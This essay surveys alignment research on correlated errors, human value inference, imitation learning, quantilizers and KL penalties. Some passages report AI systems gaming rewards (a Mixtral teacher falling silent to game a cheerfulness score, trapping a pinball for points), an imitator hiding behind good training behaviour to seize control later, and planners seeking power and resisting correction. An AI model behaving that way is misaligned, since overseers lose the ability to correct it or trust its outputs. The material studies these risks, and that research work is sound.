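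Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

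Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the other 21 passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They don't blame the written requirements, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults.

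Voting would still have helped a great deal, but it would have been much less reliable than if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that one program failed about 700 times on average, and that a majority of three would have failed about 37 times. With independent failures, a majority of three would have failed about once.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents built on models from several companies (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed together on 429 of the million later tests, compared with 115 expected. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

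That improvement came mostly from outvoting one very unreliable program, which caused more than half of all failures. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, so voting gave them little protection from shared faults. The most common fault occurred when programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

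Several programs written by one AI model are a closer match to HCH than the work of different students or of models from different companies. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of programs from one model with sets from more than one, using 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% when the three came from at least two models. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%, so adding programs from the same model did not bring the results closer to independence. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows.

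These results don't show how strongly the errors of copies of one person would correlate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that AI systems with the same weights and training data may make mistakes that are more alike than those of different people. If so, the copies in a tree built from one trained imitator could share both the person's mistakes and mistakes caused by flaws in the imitation.

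### Ten minutes each

Voting assumes that each copy can do its piece of the work. Ought, a research organisation, tested a version of this assumption with people. It hypothesised that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into parts that someone can solve without knowing the rest. If so, many people with a few minutes each could do work that normally takes one person hours.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes the experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. Programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematics problems that required code, then passed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The 103 programmers solved 4 of the 40 problems. One chain of 41 players, who had almost seven hours between them, did not fix a one-line bug. The organisers found the relay less efficient than one person working alone.

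One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the full ten minutes just to read it. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the whole problem. This supports Ought's idea that the parts need to be self-contained, but someone still has to find those parts, and understanding the problem well enough to find them can take more than ten minutes.

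The relay is a weak test of HCH. Its players had ten minutes each and worked in a single chain, whereas Christiano's copies have a few days each and can ask many sub-questions and combine the answers. Different people may also misread one another's notes, which copies of one person would do less often. But different people have an advantage over copies because they can bring different knowledge to a problem.

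The experiment also didn't test voting. The 41 players worked on the same code one after another, so each could inherit the bug from the previous player. If several players had started from scratch and compared results, they might have found it. One organiser said the problems, the teams or the software could each have been to blame, and that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question.

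### Which remedy removes which error

A developer who can't get independent copies has other ways to reduce mistakes, and each works on different ones.

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of one person, with a vote | Occasional slips, if the copies vary | The person's lasting errors and any shared bias |
| More time | Slips made in haste and unfinished work | Errors from missing knowledge |
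| Different people | Occasional slips and personal errors | Bias that the people share |
| Critics | Errors that a critic can find or an argument can do without | Errors the critic misses, if the argument depends on them |
| Checkable sub-steps | Any error that the check covers | A bad division of the problem or a faulty check |

More time to think makes mistakes rarer but may also make the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same AI models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models got most of their attempts wrong on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. But when a model gave two wrong answers to the same problem, they were more likely to match if it had reasoned. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with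 reasoning and 30% without it. A person who thinks for longer may likewise correct careless mistakes but keep their misconceptions. If so, a vote among well-rested copies would correct few of the remaining mistakes.

Different people make different errors, though their errors can still overlap, as they did among Knight and Leveson's students. If AI models are a guide, giving one person different instructions is a poor substitute for using different people. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions to a model hardly affected which tests its programs failed. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that assigning each voter a different problem-solving strategy didn't work either.

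Critics can help with mistakes that a person makes every time. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) for debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer the small questions that decide it. The paper assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that the claim is true, and Bob argues against her. Bob may replace the human answers to a small share of questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters are ideally capable, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives that many wrong answers, wherever they occur.

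The rule has a serious gap, because people may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. The share of wrong answers is also hard to measure when nobody has the right ones. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that Bob could replace just the few answers that matter to the claim, because they cover a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice might then lose even when she is right.

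Small steps make voting far more powerful. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used AI models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model dealt with a single move, and the system kept collecting answers until one was ahead by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and has only one tempting wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

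pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes, a model that is right 99% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four would raise the chance to 99%. Meyerson and colleagues' system did finish without a mistake.

The method works only if no wrong move is more likely than the right one. If the model chose the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%, waiting for one move to lead by four votes would reduce its chance of getting that move right to 16%. Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step, so the system didn't have to divide up the problem itself.

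A program that checks each step against fixed rules can reject a mistake that every copy makes, which a vote can't do. But it can't detect a missing step that the problem needs. If a house buyer never thinks to ask about flooding, none of the buyer's copies will look it up, and they could answer all their other questions correctly and still choose a house on a flood plain.

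## When is one person's peculiarity an error, and when is it what the AI should keep?

The house buyer who never thinks about flooding may also love the sound of trains and want to live near a railway line. Both are lasting peculiarities of one person, but an AI system that helps the buyer should make up for the oversight and respect the love of trains.

In a proof, an AI has no reason to keep a quirk just because it is personal. Suppose a mathematician habitually divides both sides of an equation by x without checking whether x could be zero. From x² = x, they conclude that x = 1 and miss x = 0. The habit is an error no matter how long they have had it, because the same standard of correctness applies to everyone's proofs.

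Suppose Ruth's will leaves her house to a donkey sanctuary, though most people in her position would leave it to their children. Her unusual choice isn't an error, because a will is meant to carry out her wishes. The will can still contain mistakes. Ruth may have confused two charities with similar names, or may not know that the sanctuary closed last year. An AI system that helps her draft the will should correct those mistakes but preserve her wish to help donkeys.

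### Why averaging can erase a preference

Suppose an AI system controls the heating for Anna, who is most comfortable at 17°C, while other people prefer 21°C on average. When the system asks Anna what temperature she wants, her answers vary from day to day around 17°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C.

| What the system relies on | Mean squared distance from Anna's preference | Typical distance |
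|---|---|---|
| One answer from Anna | 1 | 1°C |
| The average of four answers from Anna on different days | 0.25 | 0.5°C |
| The average of very many other people's answers | 16 | 4°C |

Unlike with the tumour estimates, asking the same person again is better here than asking someone else, because the system is meant to learn Anna's lasting difference from other people. Other people's answers are useful mainly as a first guess, before Anna has said anything. A vote has the same drawback as an average, since most people would leave Ruth's house to her children.

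### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

An AI system that should do better than Ruth, rather than only copy her, needs to know which of her habits are mistakes so that it can correct them while keeping her values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that nobody can separate a person's mistakes from their values using behaviour alone.

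They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, gives a score to everything the person might do. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

Even an observer who knows π perfectly has one equation with two unknowns. Three explanations of Ruth's will show the problem.

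| Score if the sanctuary gets the house | Score if her children get it | How Ruth chooses | Who gets the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Picks the highest score | The sanctuary |
| −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest score | The sanctuary |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores scores and follows a fixed rule | The sanctuary |

In the top row, Ruth cares about donkeys and chooses sensibly. In the middle row, she wants her children to have the house and always acts against her own wishes. An AI system that believed the middle row would try to undo her will. More observations wouldn't help, because the same trick works for everything she does. If −p is a planner that treats every score as its opposite, then

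(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The damage could be large, because whatever an AI system does for Ruth, her behaviour fits some set of values that would make the result at least half as bad as the worst the system could do.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the perverse Ruth is about as simple as the sensible one, since "pick the lowest" is no longer than "pick the highest". The Ruth who follows a fixed rule may be simpler than either, because her explanation needs only a description of her behaviour.

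A realistic account of a person also has to include which habits are biases and how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic account to be longer than the fixed-rule one, but they argue for this informally and don't prove it.

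A critic disputed that step and argued that if people really have something like values and a planner, describing both may be the shortest way to describe what they do. Physical laws and starting conditions may likewise be the shortest description of events in the universe. The same objection to simplicity could be raised in physics, since someone could propose a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

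This reply may rule out the fixed-rule Ruth, but the perverse Ruth is harder to exclude. The critic thinks a search for the simplest theory would never choose one with a needless double negative. This argument works only if the perverse version is longer, and which version needs the extra minus signs can depend on the programming language.

People constantly judge one another's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Developers could build such assumptions into an AI system. Many existing methods already assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. This assumption rules out the perverse Ruth, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. If a man arrives late because he underestimates how long every journey takes, these methods would treat his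 lateness as a preference.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that only one other hand could beat, and her opponent, Bob, is playing as confidently as if he had it. Alice stays in. She may want to win and believe, from the odds, that Bob doesn't have the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he does. If Alice were a computer program with clearly named variables, a reader could check whether she had based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, but nobody has such a program for a human brain.

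A developer could also ask Alice what she wants. That assumes people know their own values and report them accurately, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such reports can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Do considered moral judgments stay the same?

Professional philosophers examine moral arguments for a living, so their judgments should depend less than most people's on how a dilemma happens to be presented. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders.

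In the dilemma called Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. People who see Push first tend to judge both actions equally bad, while those who see Switch first are more likely to accept diverting the boxcar and still reject pushing. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

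The order of the dilemmas also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. The gap widened to 70% against 28% when the order of another pair of dilemmas encouraged the same answer.

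A larger follow-up in 2015, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. It confirmed the effect on dilemmas but not on the doctrine. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each dilemma and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

Across all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first, so the order must have changed the verdicts of at least a fifth of them. Philosophers were no less affected than the other academics. The extra reflection didn't reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these dilemmas or a stable prior opinion about them.

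Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between a safe rescue plan and a risky one that would save the same number of people on average. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky plan when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% when the same options were described by how many would be saved.

Support for the doctrine of double effect, however, was 59% among philosophers who saw Switch first and 62% among the rest, so the earlier gap had disappeared. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers new to this research took the version closest to the original, too few for a fair comparison.

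Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) found mixed results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study of five ways irrelevant details might affect the moral judgments of philosophers and laypeople. Taken together, the details influenced both groups, but only the choice between safe and risky rescues had a clear effect on the philosophers when each case was examined separately. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question mentioned the five swimmers an action would save from a shark or the fisherman it would kill. The study found no difference in either group between how people judged their own actions and those of others, though earlier researchers had reported one in philosophers.

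Not every published influence on moral judgment is real. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce a related finding. In one, people who first answered questions designed to prompt reflection did not give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

Changing one's mind between dilemmas can be rational, because one case can teach something relevant to the next. That explanation is less convincing for experts who already knew both cases. A developer who records such an expert's answers only once may mistake an effect of question order for a moral conviction. Asking again in a different order would reveal the answers that change, but not a stable answer that rests on a mistake, such as Ruth's belief that the sanctuary is still open.

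### When three psychiatrists disagree

Experts can also disagree because each consistently applies a different standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm.

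Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. The correlation was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure to 0.525, which counts only as "fair". The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders, so the labels were less reliable on the topics where a bad reply could do the most damage.

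The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. In a later interview, this psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a reply 4, the strict one nearly always gave it 2. Averaging those scores gives 3, which suggests a mediocre reply, although neither psychiatrist thought it was.

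On the same quality, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that one psychiatrist tended to score high where others scored low, but a constant difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every reply 4 and another gave every reply 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

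Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and not measurement error. The evidence for this is good on the AI's limits, where one clearly stated rule accounts for hundreds of scores, but weaker on the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement was occasion noise. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists could have chosen principles to justify scores they had already given, as Schwitzgebel suspects philosophers sometimes do with their verdicts. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their approach before rating, which would make this easier to check.

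A psychiatrist with a principled standard still doesn't have the authority that Ruth has over her own house, because the psychiatrist's ratings affect how an AI system treats other people. A clinic may have good reasons to adopt the strict psychiatrist's rule or the lenient one's. If it trains a system on the average of the psychiatrists' ratings, it adopts a compromise that none of them has defended.

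### When careful reflection has more than one possible result

Indirect normativity would avoid relying on anyone's first answers by working out what a person would value after very long reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the more general view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. One difficulty is that different ways of idealising someone may lead to different values.

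Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. If their idealised reflection includes the novel, they become an egoist and regard the book as a revelation; otherwise they remain an altruist and regard it as brainwashing. There is no independent answer to check either outcome against, because the result of the reflection is supposed to define what is valuable for that person. By contrast, if someone is convinced that two plus two is five, the wrong answer shows that their reasoning went astray.

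Giving the person all the relevant information doesn't clearly settle whether a peculiarity is an error. Carlsmith imagines a vastly more knowledgeable version of himself who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons his present self can't understand. His present self would rather have happy puppies, and can't tell whether the other version has discovered something precious or has become an alien. Asking an idealised self to choose the right kind of reflection is circular, because someone would first have to decide how to idealise that self.

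This differs from ordinary noise. Anna's answers scatter around a single preferred temperature, so averaging them brings the system closer to it. Ruth's reflections might end in either of two settled convictions, one favouring donkeys and the other her grandchildren, and she would endorse nothing in between. Nobody knows how common such splits would be. The philosophers in the 2015 study typically spent less than two minutes on each dilemma, even with the enforced delay, so their order effects may fade with years of thought.

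There is a good case for accepting any conclusion that a person reaches by a reasonable route. People's attachments to their families and home towns depend on where they happened to grow up, and few would call those attachments errors. If Ruth would be content with either conclusion and both meet her own standards for careful thinking, she has little reason to complain about either. Carlsmith argues that people have to create themselves by choosing, and can't simply defer to a self they would become. An AI system could therefore show Ruth both conclusions and let her choose. But the present Ruth would be choosing with the blind spots that reflection was supposed to remove.

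The case for consulting many people is stronger when a decision affects many people. If one person's reflection guides a system that millions use, a persuasive novel that person happened to read could affect them all. Consulting others makes the result depend less on how one person's thinking happened to develop, and shows which conclusions recur. Coherent extrapolated volition, another proposal for idealising values, would have an AI system act on the wishes people would converge on if they knew more and thought better. But their wishes may not converge, or may converge because the same misleading argument persuaded everyone.

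An AI system can consult many people without averaging their answers. Jafari and colleagues suggest storing each rating with the approach behind it, and making the system more cautious or bringing in a person where experts disagree most. For Ruth's will, the system could ask lawyers about the tax and charity experts about the sanctuary, and let Ruth decide who gets the house.

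## Does human error undermine the safety argument for imitation?

An AI system that imitated Ruth might choose the wrong charity, but it almost certainly wouldn't try to take over the world, because Ruth wouldn't. People make mistakes all the time, and very few of those mistakes are catastrophes. The safety argument for the copycat and similar systems has two premises:

1. People almost never cause a catastrophe.
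2. A good imitator acts like a person.

If both are true, a good imitator almost never causes a catastrophe.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of this argument about human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and Cohen and Hutter think very few people with such control would accept extinction. An AI system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. Because training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, they expect anyone who predicts such an outcome to justify every step of their reasoning.

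The two premises can fail separately. Suppose a person makes a catastrophic choice with probability p, and the imitator's choice differs from the person's with probability ε. Then

chance of catastrophe in one decision ≤ p + ε

Here p is error copied from the person and ε is error the imitator introduces. If p is one in a billion and ε is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only that the risk is no more than about one in a thousand. The real risk is probably far lower, since most mismatches are harmless, such as a different choice of word. But the person's good record can't show that, because it doesn't cover what the imitator does when it departs from the person.

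### Human conduct under human conditions

When Grilo (2024) posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. People's restraint may have had little to do with it. Even if 20 people had held such power and none had misused it, we couldn't rule out that 14% of people would, because at that rate all 20 would still behave well about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In fact, nobody has held total power, so Barnett says we have "zero data".

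Grilo replied that most people gain little from extra wealth beyond a certain point and wouldn't take large risks to get it, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett agreed about the risks, but would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent, given the chance. He thinks imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts it will produce extremely powerful systems.

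Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to think human values are different. AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and their values might then give "essentially random answers". It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In one example from the discussion of these problems, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Ordinary moral instincts offer little guidance on whether the player may switch the game off, or whether saving it first makes a difference.

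An imitator could face such conditions from its first day. If it runs as thousands of copies, each a thousand times faster than Ruth, we need to know what Ruth would do in that position. Recordings of her ordinary life don't show this, and even if the imitator predicted her behavior correctly, that behavior might be alarming.

Safety also depends on whom the system imitates. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Grilo's post, pointed out that some people want most of humanity dead, and that a system could imitate them. Grilo thinks such people won't be able to afford the most powerful models. That is a claim about who will control AI, and it doesn't make imitation itself safer.

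### Rare acts at scale

If a person would commit some harmful act once in a million decisions, a system that makes a billion decisions the way that person does will commit it about a thousand times. A thousand forged invoices are not a catastrophe, and societies already cope with rare crimes among billions of people. But some acts, such as releasing a dangerous virus, can cause a catastrophe even if they happen only once.

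The average also doesn't show how the harmful acts are distributed. Random lapses would be scattered, and other copies could catch some of them, but all the copies would share any lasting trait behind the acts. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion decisions are harmful, which is much more dangerous even though the expected number of harmful decisions is still a thousand.

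Imitating many people instead of one makes a collective failure less likely, but it raises the chance of including someone malicious. Suppose one person in 100,000 would release the virus if given the chance. A randomly chosen person is very unlikely to be one of them. Data from a million people would include about ten such people, and an imitator that reproduced everyone's behaviour in proportion would sometimes act like one of the ten.

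### When the imitator gets the person wrong

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by David Krueger, concerns only the imitator's errors. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to imitate them will probably learn to plan, but probably not exactly as they do. For example, someone might plan a few years ahead with limited ambitions, while the model learns to plan without those limits. A system with no limit on its ambitions could have reason to gather power and resist correction, whatever its goal.

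Krueger was unsure how serious this is. He noted that small mistakes in the imitation might be harmless and that developers could restrict the model to rule out this kind of planning.

In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that the data would quickly rule out a model in which people plan without limits. If people planned that way, the recordings would show them trying to take over the world, and they don't. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he pictured a neural network learning in sudden jumps. It might learn planning first and the human limits on planning only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter add that an imitator has to explain its whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people in most settings and like perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated.

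Krueger's argument is one of six that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut, all concerning an imitator that goes wrong. In another, a hidden part of the system imitates well during training so that it can seize control later. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's only useful job during training is to approve the imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something that always approves. They concede that their reply isn't conclusive.

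Choosing wiser people to imitate wouldn't answer any of these six objections, because a system could misunderstand even a very good person. Rebutting all six would still leave open whether the people are safe to copy.

### Choosing from the best of human behaviour

A faithful imitator is only about as good as the person it imitates, so developers have a reason to look for something better that stays close to human behaviour. One proposal is the quantilizer, invented by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by a score, such as expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction q, favouring actions the person is more likely to take.

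Let D(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cut-off have a probability of zero. The rest originally had a total probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

If h(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

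Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the person's, or 100 times when q is 1%. The worst case arises when every harmful action gets a high score.

| How often the person does something harmful | Quantilizer, top 10% | Quantilizer, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | At most 1 in 100,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 1 in 100 |
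| 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 10 | No protection |

If the person is tired or careless enough to move down a row in the table, the limit on the chance of catastrophe becomes 100 times higher. In the bottom row, the top 1% could consist entirely of harmful actions. If the developer has only an imperfect imitation of the person, its errors can grow too, and the limit becomes (p + ε) ÷ q.

Selecting for high scores filters out errors that lower the score and makes errors that raise it more common. Suppose an honest bookkeeper accidentally overstates profits in 0.1% of sets of accounts and understates them in another 0.1%. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% by reported profit would drop the understatements, but overstatements could make up 10% of the accounts it picks.

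Variation in the quality of a person's work can also help. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% about 2.67. With twice the spread, the top 10% would average about 3.5 of the original standard deviations above the mean. A developer could then gain more from the top 10% than from the top 1% at the original spread, while multiplying the harm by at most 10 instead of 100. This works only if higher scores reflect better work.

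The bound also holds only if people usually avoid the harms that the score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* suggests this might be reasonable because a teacher may forget to list some possible failures, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This reasoning fails when people share a bias, because they will neither list nor avoid a mistake they don't recognise.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the method on recordings of people playing three simple computer games. Each system received a score that didn't fully match the real goal. In video pinball, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating. Quantilizers achieved the real goal better than a score-maximising system in all three games. A 1% quantilizer also did much better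 than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

The bound can become useless in a long task. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as the person to follow a particular plan. Choosing once among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a good model of which plans people would make. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, under an added assumption about the costs.

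A reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. Developers can get a similar effect without special training by drawing 100 answers from an imitator and keeping the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be from the imitator alone, but each decision takes about 100 times as much computing.

### Penalties that keep a model near its starting point

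Developers more often reward a language model and penalise its KL divergence from a starting model that imitates people, as OpenAI did with its summariser. A 1% quantilizer's KL divergence from its starting distribution is log(1 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6 nats.

Limiting a system to 4.6 nats doesn't give the same protection as a 1% quantilizer. Suppose an act has probability p under the starting model and P after training. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

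P log(P ÷ p) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P) ÷ (1 − p)]

With p at one in a million, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats is enough to raise P to about 38%, whereas the quantilizer would limit P to one in 10,000. KL divergence is an average over everything the system does, so one rare act can account for nearly all of the divergence allowed.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a further problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The penalty keeps the system near a model of people, but not necessarily near people themselves. They study an ideal imitator that considers every explanation of human behaviour a computer program could express, and gives simpler explanations more weight. One such explanation is that Ruth acts normally until it first snows in July, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Until it snows in July, her behaviour fits this explanation as well as the ordinary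 one.

If the extra rule takes 10 bits to write down, the imitator gives this explanation at least 1/1,024 of the weight it gives the ordinary one. A reward-seeking system can wait for the snow and then switch, with a total penalty of about 7 nats, even if Ruth would never behave that way. More recordings of Ruth help very little, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

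Cohen and colleagues tested part of this idea with the language model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get replies that another program scored as cheerful, and allowed it 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

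Ten nats is enough for a trained model to always do something that the original model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. The experiment supports their claim that reward training can find and amplify simple behaviour that people rarely or never show. It doesn't confirm the full theorem, because they consider current models too weak for that.

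This also clarifies the dispute with Krueger. Even an ideal imitator might behave in inhuman ways in a new situation. Simply sampling its answers will rarely produce such behaviour, but training with rewards pushes the system towards it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give a harmful act probabilities of 0%, 1% and 3%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help. As long as one of the explanations is correct, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action.

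*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, proves that an imitator that can ask a person for help can keep an event unlikely if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge, and that its requests soon become rare. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024. Such an imitator would also reproduce the person's own harmful acts, and a reward-seeking system could still make those acts more common.

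### Is mediocre behaviour safe enough?

Human error offers some protection against disasters that require skill, but it makes accidents more likely. If taking over the world required a thousand correct steps in a row, and a system got each one right 99% of the time, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. But a system with the same error rate that took a thousand steps to run a chemical plant would almost certainly make a mistake, and one mistake might cause an explosion.

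Cohen originally hoped that many fast imitators of ordinary people could prevent others from building dangerous AI. They would need speed, numbers and power that no person has had, so they would be operating outside the conditions in which people have a good record. In the comments on his post, Dai also argued that safe imitators would probably arrive too late, because an imitator has to learn human values and quirks in detail, while a dangerous reward-seeking system can ignore whatever doesn't help it. Cohen replied that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people think.

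Developers who have a safe but mediocre imitator will still want better results. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict AI systems that plan over the long term but be more lenient with imitators. For that to work, regulators would have to recognise when a developer has turned an imitator into something else, for example by adding rewards.

### How human-like does a safe system need to be?

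In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith questions whether safety requires a close match to human motives. He responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to humans. Carlsmith accepts that nearly right values could be disastrous in a system that reshapes the world to fit them. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely, and thinks this goal tolerates much more error.

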